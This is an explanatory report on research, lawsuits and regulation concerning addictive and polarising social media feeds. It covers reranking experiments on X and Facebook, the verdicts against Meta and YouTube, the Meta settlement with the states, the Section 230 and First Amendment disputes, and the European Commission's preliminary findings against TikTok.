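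Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a new feed. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring of roughly twenty tweets, with ties broken at random. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement-ranked feed. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, so the new feed contained less hostility towards the user's own party but about as much towards the other party.

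When two tweets had the same score, the researchers put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This small change made the feed much less hostile and stopped it from favouring the user's own side. But the experiment was a simulation with only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. Nobody used the new feed over time, so the study cannot show whether people would have used Twitter less or felt better.

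A real platform could predict users' survey answers, as YouTube does, and add the predictions to each post's score. A survey of regret could work similarly but would ask about the whole visit, such as whether someone was glad to have spent the last forty minutes scrolling. The company would then have to work out which posts or features kept people on visits they regretted, which is harder than finding out whether they enjoyed a particular video.

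### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can instead decide in advance what a feed should show less of. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) turns social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a goal for ranking. A language model scores each political post on eight points, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The feed can then rank high-scoring posts lower.

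Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried this on real feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of the 2024 election. After three days of normal use, an extension changed some people's feeds for a week. One experiment pushed down every post showing at least four of the eight attitudes, so people saw 91 per cent fewer such posts than the control group did. The other added such posts, so people saw 23 per cent more.

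The researchers measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party rather than disagreement over policy. They asked people to rate their feelings about the other party's supporters on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Participants also rated their emotions on 100-point scales within the feed. Anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 among those who saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by about as much among those who saw more. These changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

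Two degrees is a small change, and because of chance the true effects could be much smaller or larger than those measured. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, as would be expected if the posts were the cause, and 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The treatment was also much better targeted than chronological order, because the extension removed nearly all of one kind of post, whereas switching X's algorithm off changes a little of everything. That may be why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on hostility and Gauthier and colleagues did not. The sample left out people whose feeds contained little politics, so the average X user would probably change less.

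### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. X uses a version of it for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts. A note appears only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. For a feed, the software can estimate how much each side would value a post and rank the post by the lower estimate.

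| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bill on veterans' health care | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attack on a Republican senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Report on a dispute over water rights | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking by average puts the attack above the water report. The bridging score reverses that order, because enthusiasm on one side cannot offset dislike on the other.

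Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this method and four others on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. Their browser extension altered the feeds of American desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. The main sample was 9,386 people who kept it installed for at least a week.

- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with others that a language model rated at least 3 out of 5 for both the average Democrat and the average Republican.
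- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as judged by software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund the study.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also subtracted points for insults, moral outrage and similar rhetoric.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative taking a liberal position.
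- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leaning, up to 15 per cent of what a user saw.

The next table compares each with a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. Polarisation is measured in standard deviations and use in minutes a day. Differences in bold are statistically significant.

| | Polarisation | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
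| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of roughly 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the rise in American polarisation over two and a half years. The change is very small, but it is in the same direction as the one Piccardi and colleagues found, and it comes from a much longer test.

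Diverse Approval, the only method that rewarded estimated approval from both parties, had the smallest effect. This may be weak evidence about bridging in general, because no actual Democrats or Republicans rated the posts. A language model guessed their approval, and the researchers did not systematically check its guesses. Add News did best, though the people who saw the extra news knew no more about current events than the control group.

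Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, on a measure that combined questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people didn't follow. Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts to make room. A feed can evidently make people a little less hostile while pleasing them less, so ranking by stated preferences and ranking for social benefits may produce different feeds.

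### What the company would lose

Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement as small and sometimes positive, and conclude that the economics do not rule out healthier algorithms. The effects are small in minutes, but participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X in the browser where the extension ran, so the average changes amount to a loss of about 7 per cent on Facebook and a gain of about 11 per cent on X. A company that pursues gains of 0.2 per cent, as YouTube did, would not consider a 7 per cent loss small. The extension could not measure phone use, so nobody knows whether participants made up the difference there.

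The gain on X is more surprising because it suggests that the company's own ranking was not the best even for keeping people on the site. People also liked, shared and commented more, which suggests that they found more to respond to, rather than scrolling for longer because they could not find what they wanted.

Other evidence indicates that hostile posts do increase use somewhat. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, one of Stray's co-authors, had earlier led a field experiment in which toxic posts increased engagement. Piccardi and colleagues saw no significant change in use in their first analysis, but The Decoder reported that in the published version people with the less hostile feed spent slightly less time on X. The loss of use seems to depend on the platform and the ranking method. It is clearest for chronological order, which discards predictions of engagement.

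### Instructions written by the user

In all these methods, someone other than the user decides what a good feed is. Language models make it possible for users to describe the feed they want. Someone might write, "Fewer arguments about politics, more woodwork, and my sister's posts first." The model scores how well each post fits the request, and the software sorts the feed by score. A system by Kolluri and colleagues, described in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), comes close to this by letting people re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Stanford University (2025) presents the extension used by Piccardi and colleagues as a step towards giving users such control.

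Written instructions are appealing because people give them before they start scrolling, much as participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment set their limits the day before. The feed would then follow a considered wish instead of the last thing that made someone pause. But Milli's simulated feed suggests that many people would, in effect, ask to see less of the other party. Speed is also an obstacle. Stray and colleagues allowed their rankings only half a second, so they had the slower language models rate posts in advance and used a faster program to sort the feed as it loaded. Few people use the controls that feeds already offer, and writing instructions takes more effort than pressing a button.

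Telling a feed what content to show also doesn't make it end. A user could add "stop after half an hour", but then the company would have to obey an instruction that directly reduces its income.

### When everyone's feed changes

Each of these experiments changed some people's feeds while everyone else kept writing posts to suit the old ranking. The 2020 project on Meta's platforms also included a test that removed reshared posts, which Facebook's integrity team had blamed for spreading misinformation. Stray and colleagues note that this test too had no effect on polarisation. That does not refute the staff's warnings. The Polish party that turned negative was responding to how Facebook ranked posts for the whole country, and a test on individual users leaves the party with the same reason to attack its opponents.

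Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a platform applies them to everyone, because politicians and journalists would then gain by writing more constructively. But they could also learn to phrase the same attacks in the calm, curious tone that the software ranks highly. The history of Facebook's formula suggests that some would do so as soon as they benefited from it.

A single company's test may also exaggerate how much use it would lose under an industry-wide rule. When Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm from Facebook and Instagram, people could still switch to TikTok's. If every large platform had to change at once, people wouldn't have that option, and each company would probably lose less use than Meta did in the experiment.

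### Wellbeing and compulsive use

Most of these findings are about politics. The evidence on how people feel is more limited, and much of it concerns the moment of reading. In Milli's survey, engagement-ranked tweets made people angrier but also slightly happier. Hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were using X.

The longer studies found no lasting effect on wellbeing. Using X with or without its algorithm for seven weeks did not significantly change people's life satisfaction. Stray and colleagues asked participants how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and the difference between the treated and control groups was almost exactly zero. Their sample was large enough that an effect of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. In "Digital Addiction", paying people to use their phones less improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard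 deviations. If the two indexes are roughly comparable, cutting down on phone use probably improves wellbeing more than reading a better selection of posts for the same length of time.

None of the reported outcomes measures compulsive use, meaning use that a person wants to reduce and finds hard to control. The closest is time spent, which does not always fall when a feed becomes less hostile. Under the ranking that both promoted constructive posts and pushed down toxic ones, people were less polarised but spent about half a minute more a day on X, the opposite of what someone trying to use it less would want.

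## American lawsuits and state laws on addictive feeds

In June 2019 Harris told a Senate committee that only outside pressure had ever made technology companies change. The following month Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act, or SMART Act, which would have banned infinite scroll, most autoplay, and streaks and similar awards. Feeds would have had to stop until the user asked for more by some means other than scrolling. Each platform would also have had to block users after 30 minutes a day unless they chose otherwise, a choice they would have had to renew every month.

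The SMART Act covered every social media company, so none would have lost viewers to a rival that kept autoplay. That would have dealt with the arms race Harris described in 2013, but only by having Congress design the controls of apps that adults use by choice. The bill had no co-sponsors and never came to a vote.

### What counts as an addictive feed

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, are narrower. They protect only people under 18, and they restrict personalisation but not infinite scroll. Both laws define an "addictive feed" as one that uses information about a person or their device to select or rank other users' posts for them. A service may still show search results or posts from accounts the user follows.

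The state laws therefore treat a feed as addictive if it offers a boy chess videos because he has watched chess, even if he closes it after five minutes. They exclude an endless list of the newest posts from accounts he follows, however long he scrolls. This definition is at least practical, because a regulator can more easily check what data a ranking system uses than whether a child wanted to stop. It also has some experimental support, because people used Facebook and Instagram less when Guess and colleagues gave them chronological feeds. Those people could switch to TikTok and YouTube, but the state laws cover those services too.

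| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed for a minor | Only with a parent's verified consent | Only with a parent's verified consent |
| Notifications without a parent's consent | None from midnight to 6 am or in school hours | None from midnight to 6 am |
| Default limit on the feed | One hour a day | None |
| Age checks due to start | 1 January 2027 | 25 January 2027 |

New York published its final rules on 28 July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Large platforms will have to use outside companies to check users' ages, so adults will have to prove their age too. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, describes one such company, which scans a user's face or checks where their e-mail address has been used before. An address known to a mortgage lender, for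 example, probably belongs to an adult.

California's law has been in litigation for most of its existence. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in 2024, and federal judge Edward Davila blocked the limits on notifications that December. He noted that they would stop Facebook from telling a teenager about a team's victory during the restricted hours but let the sports broadcaster ESPN do so. He did not block the feed rules, and an appeals court held in 2025 that companies would have to challenge those rules individually. Meta filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that November, and Google and TikTok also sued.

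On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block the feed rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*), and again later that month. Google and Meta then turned to the appeals court, where California opposed them in September. In late November, Alajaji (2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*) still expected the law to take effect on 1 January.

A second California law, AB 1709, is due to take effect the same day. It bars platforms from offering addictive features to anyone under 16. According to the law firm Orrick, it keeps SB 976's definition of an addictive feed, also counts autoplay as an addictive feature, and lets regulators add others. For children under 16, California has thus adopted part of what the SMART Act proposed.

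### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

While legislatures worked on how feeds should be designed in future, thousands of people sued over harm they said they had already suffered. The first case to reach a jury was brought by a 20-year-old Californian whom the court called K.G.M., or Kaley. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had become addicted, and that the apps had made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

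Her lawyers had two main theories: that the product was dangerous because of its design (a design-defect claim), and that its maker knew of a danger users would not recognise and did not tell them (a failure-to-warn claim). In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the claims of strict product liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove that the maker was careless. She let the plaintiffs argue instead that the companies had been negligent in designing their services and in failing to warn about them, and what employees knew then became central to the case.

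Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a message in which a Meta employee likened Instagram to a drug and the staff to pushers. An internal document from 2018 argued that Instagram should attract children before their teens to succeed with teenagers. Zuckerberg testified that the company had once set goals for time spent but no longer did. The employee's message helps show that people inside the company had noticed a possible danger, which a failure-to-warn claim requires, but it proves little about what Instagram does to children.

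The companies mainly disputed causation, arguing that Kaley's difficulties came from turmoil at home and other troubles. Meta pointed to her medical records. YouTube also argued that it is a video service, not social media. Neither side could test how Kaley would have fared without Instagram, but California law did not require experimental proof. Negligence has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but it need not be the only cause, so jurors could believe much of what Meta said about Kaley's family and still find against the company.

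On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for 30. It also found that both had acted with malice, which allowed it to add $3 million in punitive damages. Under California law, consciously disregarding other people's safety can count as malice, even without a wish to hurt anyone. The punitive damages were split the same way, so Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million.

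That is a trivial sum for Meta, but if 2,000 other plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion. Lawyers use early trials like this one, called bellwethers, to judge what the remaining cases are worth.

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict. She refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that throughout the trial their lawyers had questioned whether the evidence strayed into content for which the law shields them from liability. The appeals court may well have to decide that question.

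### New Mexico's two trials against Meta

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta on different claims. New Mexico's attorney general had sued the company under a consumer-protection law, alleging that it misled the public about the safety of its platforms, including the risk of child sexual exploitation. A company can break such a law by misdescribing its platform's dangers, whatever kind of feed it uses, and the state did not have to prove that Instagram had injured a particular child.

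The judge told jurors to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The estimate was large, given that Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. He ruled on 6 August that it had, comparing its platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out the evidence, including more of Meta's internal documents:

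- Witnesses described a report from as early as 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like".
- A May 2020 presentation, "Teen Fundamentals", told staff that the part of the brain responsible for judgment and foresight is the last to mature. One of its graphics linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.
- An August 2022 presentation estimated that 18.3 per cent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. It put the share using it late at night, when most people would be asleep, at 7.4 per cent.

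The graphic about notifications describes what a short test would show, but Facebook's year-long test eventually showed the opposite. The documents are strong evidence that Meta had considered these risks, but weaker evidence of how much harm followed.

Biedscheid relied partly on an estimate of the harm by the health scientist Zachary Ward. After adjusting for other influences recorded in a state survey, Ward concluded that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He attributed 21 per cent of all cases of having at least one mental health concern to social media. The two figures imply that nearly half of this age group had at least one concern (0.10 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.48), so the category must include much milder distress as well. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in surveys of this kind. Students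 who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression, but depression may also lead students to use social media more often.

Biedscheid accepted that genes, poverty, family and other companies' apps also affect children's mental health. He cited a survey in which 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 50 per cent used Instagram. But he found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of the crisis, and he ordered the company to pay $567 million to reduce the harm, on top of the jury's $375 million.

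*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the judge also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The limit averages about three hours a day, so it would restrain only heavy users. The order covers one state and sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta said it would appeal.

Biedscheid would not order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or the ranking of posts, partly because of the law on speech. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, he also reasoned that legislators or the executive should deal with features found across the industry, because removing them from Meta alone could damage the company's ability to compete. Harris had made much the same argument to Google's employees in 2013.

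### The federal trial and the settlement

The largest case came to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. More than two dozen states had sued Meta in federal court, two years after Haugen made Facebook's internal research public. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first. In their opening statement, summarised in Law360's *'Profits Won'*, the states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to young people and putting profit ahead of their safety. Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have departed from its findings.

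On 26 August, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general of states and territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal the same day. New Mexico did not join. Meta will pay the money over ten years, an average of at most about $1.7 billion a year, compared with revenue of roughly $200 billion in 2025.

According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement requires Meta to limit users under 18 to a set amount of time each day and block their access at night, unless a parent lifts the restriction. How strict the rules become depends on Meta's competitors.

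| | Meta alone | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Payment | $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Because the companies compete for attention, the contract requires Meta to give up a second hour of a teenager's day only if the teenager can't spend it on TikTok instead. The states now have a financial incentive of about $5 billion to press the other three companies.

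Meta must also silence notifications to minors from 10 pm to 7 am and during school hours, hide like counts from them, and submit to an independent auditor. The default time limit resembles the one TikTok introduced in 2023, which achieved little because teenagers could dismiss it themselves. Meta's limit, which only a parent can lift, should work considerably better, at least for teenagers whose parents keep it and whose accounts show their real age.

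The settlement changes the feed itself less. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalisation, but most people leave such settings alone. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Jennifer King, who points out that infinite scroll remains. Meetali Jain of the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law complained that the deal leaves too much to parents when the companies should be designing safe products. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, welcomed the auditor but expected that the states would have to keep its reports confidential, so outside researchers could not learn whether the limits work.

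Because Meta agreed to these restrictions, the court did not have to decide whether the states could have imposed them. Individuals and school districts are still pursuing claims in the same federal litigation, and Meta can still raise both of its main legal defences against them.

### Whether design can be separated from speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook. The First Amendment, which protects speech from government, is a separate obstacle because deciding what to publish is itself a form of speech. Both defences are much weaker if the harm comes from the design of the service rather than the posts.

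Parents of young men who died in a car crash sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. They said it encouraged teenagers to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. In 2021, an appeals court let the lawsuit proceed because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users had posted.

Feeds are harder to divide in this way, and judges who agree on the principle disagree about how it applies to infinite scroll. In 2023 the federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered the disputed features one at a time. She let the plaintiffs pursue their complaints about weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. She ruled that Section 230 barred their design claims about endless feeds and ranking algorithms, though they could still argue that the companies should have warned people. Kuhl, in Los Angeles, allowed a jury to consider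 how the feeds were designed. In New Mexico, Biedscheid held Meta liable for the effects of its features but declined to order changes to its algorithms because, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, this would "directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed".

Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thinks the distinction between features and posts is false. He argues that an Instagram showing only videos of paint drying would addict or hurt nobody, even with autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications. In his view, the features matter only because of what they deliver, so a suit about the features is really about the posts. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) likewise treats talk of product design as a way around both protections.

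Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has long stressed that Section 230 lets a service win quickly, often before the expensive exchange of documents begins, whereas a First Amendment defence can take years. Whether or not Meta deserved to lose, small forums are at risk if any plaintiff can avoid Section 230 by writing "design" in the complaint. Large companies will pay their lawyers, but a small forum may have to close, or its owner may delete lawful posts that could provoke a suit.

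The plaintiffs answer that they seek damages for how the companies built their products, regardless of which videos were playing. A child who loses three hours of sleep to cooking videos is as tired as one who loses them to something worse. Masnick's paint-drying feed shows that content is necessary for the harm, but not that design adds nothing. Similarly, few people would play slot machines if they paid no money, but regulators still have good reason to care how fast the machines spin.

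A better test keeps the videos the same and changes the feature. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran one with 76 Netflix users, and found that people watched less per day and in shorter sessions with autoplay turned off. Since the catalogue was the same, autoplay must have accounted for the difference. No similar test can isolate ranking, because changing the ranking changes which posts people see. Design therefore looks separable from speech for autoplay, time limits and night-time notifications, but largely inseparable for the ranking algorithm. Infinite scroll belongs with autoplay on this view, though Gonzalez Rogers and Biedscheid were less sure.

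The First Amendment therefore matters most for laws such as SB 976, which regulate ranking directly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to allow and promote as protected expression, but said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Davila took up that question and wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his view, a platform makes a moral judgment when it removes posts about self-harm, but only predicts what someone will watch when it recommends cat videos.

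The description fits YouTube's 2016 ranking method fairly well, but it fits most current feeds less well because companies add their own judgments to the predictions. YouTube ranks videos lower if its evaluators consider them misleading, and Facebook stopped giving angry reactions any weight. Both choices put opinions about what people should see into a ranking formula. A court could protect those judgments and still let states restrict the use of a child's viewing history, but the software combines everything into one score.

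The companies' two defenses may conflict, because Section 230 covers other people's speech while the First Amendment protects a company's own. A different appeals court ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 gave it no immunity for recommending a dangerous "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died. Goldman and others reply that publishers always choose what to print, and that Congress meant to protect online services when they do the same. If courts reject that reply, a company that persuades them its recommendations are its own speech may lose Section 230 immunity for those recommendations.

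The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) that teenagers have a right to receive what other users post, so a law that withholds recommendations without a parent's permission infringes their rights even if the algorithm expresses nothing. This argument has a strong precedent in the Supreme Court's 2011 decision to strike down a California law that stopped shops from selling violent video games to minors, although their parents could still buy them. SB 976 is less restrictive because teenagers can still find any post by searching for it or following its author, but people seldom search for something they don't know exists. Davila's mirror does not answer this objection.

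### Addiction or habit

All of these laws and suits use the word "addiction", which no standard manual of psychiatry applies to social media. The American Psychiatric Association's manual recognises one behavioural addiction, gambling, and lists internet gaming as a subject for further study. The World Health Organization added gaming disorder to the edition of its classification that took effect in 2022. To be diagnosed, a person must have impaired control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite harm, normally for at least a year.

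Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified in New Mexico, sees the same pattern in her patients and described "an explosion of people presenting with addiction" to digital media. Diagnostic manuals lag behind clinical practice, and American psychiatrists began classifying gambling with the addictions only in 2013. But a doctor in an addiction clinic sees the worst-affected people and cannot tell from them how common the problem is elsewhere. Meta's witnesses, like its researchers, preferred the term "problematic use", which also has legal advantages for the company.

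Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on the rule researchers use to define addiction. The widely used Bergen scale asks six questions, such as how often someone has tried to cut down without success, and scores each answer from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"). Suppose a student answers "sometimes", or 3, to all six, for a total of 18. She counts as addicted under a rule that requires "sometimes" or more on at least four questions, but falls well short of the cut-off of 24 that other researchers have proposed. In 2021, the psychologist Cecilia Cheng and colleagues pooled studies from 32 countries and found a prevalence of about 5 per cent under the strictest rules and about 25 per cent under the loosest.

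Estimates of problematic use by Meta's own researchers also vary, from at most 3.1 per cent of American Facebook users to 18.3 per cent of teenagers on Instagram. Differences in age and in the definition of problematic use each explain some of the gap.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, psychologists who study habits, argue that the addiction label is itself harmful. For *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), they surveyed 380 adult Instagram users in the United States. Eighteen per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most of the others who felt addicted have a habit, an action that a familiar cue sets off without much thought, such as opening Instagram while waiting for a lift. A person can have a strong habit without craving or withdrawal.

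They then ran an experiment with 824 more users. Those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less able to control it and blamed themselves more for overusing the app. This only partly supports Eyal's claim that people who hear they are powerless will try less hard, because the experiment measured how people felt shortly afterwards, not whether they later used Instagram more. The participants were also adults, whereas the lawsuits are mostly about children.

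Companies may still be responsible for heavy use even if it is a habit rather than an addiction. Eyal's Hook was a method for building habits, and the participants in "Digital Addiction" had trouble with self-control whether or not a psychiatrist would have diagnosed a disorder. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Someone with a habit can often weaken it by removing the cue or adding a delay, as the app one sec does, while someone with an addiction may need treatment. Kaley's jury did not have to decide which term applied, because negligence depends on whether carelessness contributed to an injury and does not require a diagnosis.

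The wording of warnings is a more immediate problem. Biedscheid ordered Meta to display them, and another California law, listed by the legal tracker Ungovr, requires mental health labels for minors on addictive platforms from 1 January 2027. If Anderson and Wood are right, telling teenagers on a label that they are hooked could make them less confident that they can stop. A label with instructions for turning off notifications would avoid that risk, and a platform could test both versions before the law made either permanent.

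## European Union action against addictive design

The European Commission, which enforces European Union law on the largest platforms, can act against addictive design without proving that a feed has injured anyone. Kaley's lawyers, by contrast, had to persuade a jury that Instagram and YouTube had contributed to her illness. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, a very large platform breaks the law if it fails to properly assess the risks its design creates or does too little about them. In 2026 the Commission accused TikTok and Meta of both failures. It also proposed two new laws that explicitly mention addictive design, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act.

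The Commission's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet issued a decision or a fine against either company over addictive design. The proposals will not be binding until the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, agree on a text.

### How the Digital Services Act reaches design

*Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), explains how the Commission applies the DSA to addictive design, a term the law does not use. Article 34 obliges very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 obliges them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A company that concludes its endless feed may keep teenagers from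 sleeping must therefore take effective steps to reduce that risk. Failing to assess the risk would itself breach Article 34. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

Two other articles are less useful against feeds. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, which fits a hidden cancel button better than an openly endless feed. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 28 requires all but the smallest platforms to protect the minors who use them. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on that duty suggest that platforms turn off, by default, features that can contribute to excessive use (Galissaire, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, 2026), but the guidelines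 are not binding and cover only minors.

Risk assessment has an advantage over a list of banned features because the company holds data that outsiders lack and can examine features unknown to legislators. The drawback is that the company assesses its own risks. Negreiro and Anaç note complaints from civil society groups that platforms' claims in these reports do not always match the data they provide.

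### The case against TikTok

The European Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and published its preliminary findings on 6 February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. The Commission argued that constantly "rewarding" users with new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". This resembles what Harris wrote about variable rewards, but the Commission was more cautious about the effect, saying only that such design "may" lead to compulsive behaviour.

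Investigators examined TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to their questions, reviewed the research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The public has seen little of this evidence. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026*, the spokesman Thomas Regnier gave a few figures:

- TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, and most of them are children.
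- Children aged 13 to 18 use it far more than any other platform after midnight.
- Seven per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it.

The claim that most users are children cannot be right. The EU has only about 80 million people under 18, so they would make up less than half of TikTok's users even if all of them had accounts. The midnight figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the most popular app among teenagers will probably be the most popular at night too. Four or five hours a day is a lot, but the figure alone does not show that the children wanted to stop, or that the four features kept them on the app.

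The Commission's case depends more on what TikTok did with its own figures than on these. It accuses the company of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could easily check both, and they are more informative than total hours, since someone who watches for two hours on a Saturday afternoon differs from someone who opens the app six times between midnight and four. Neither measure shows whether a person was trying to stop. To learn that, TikTok would have to match its records with survey answers, as Facebook's researchers did for their 2019 study of problematic use.

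The Commission also judged TikTok's existing tools ineffective, because the screen-time reminders are easy to dismiss and the parental controls demand time and skill from parents. In TikTok's own test, its default limit cut teenagers' use by 1.4 per cent, which supports the criticism of the reminders. The criticism of parental controls departs further from American practice, because the laws in California and New York and Meta's settlement with the states all let parents decide whether a restriction stays.

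The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for example by adopting a different recommender system, introducing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and disabling infinite scroll "over time". "Over time" could mean after someone has been scrolling for a while, or in stages over several months.

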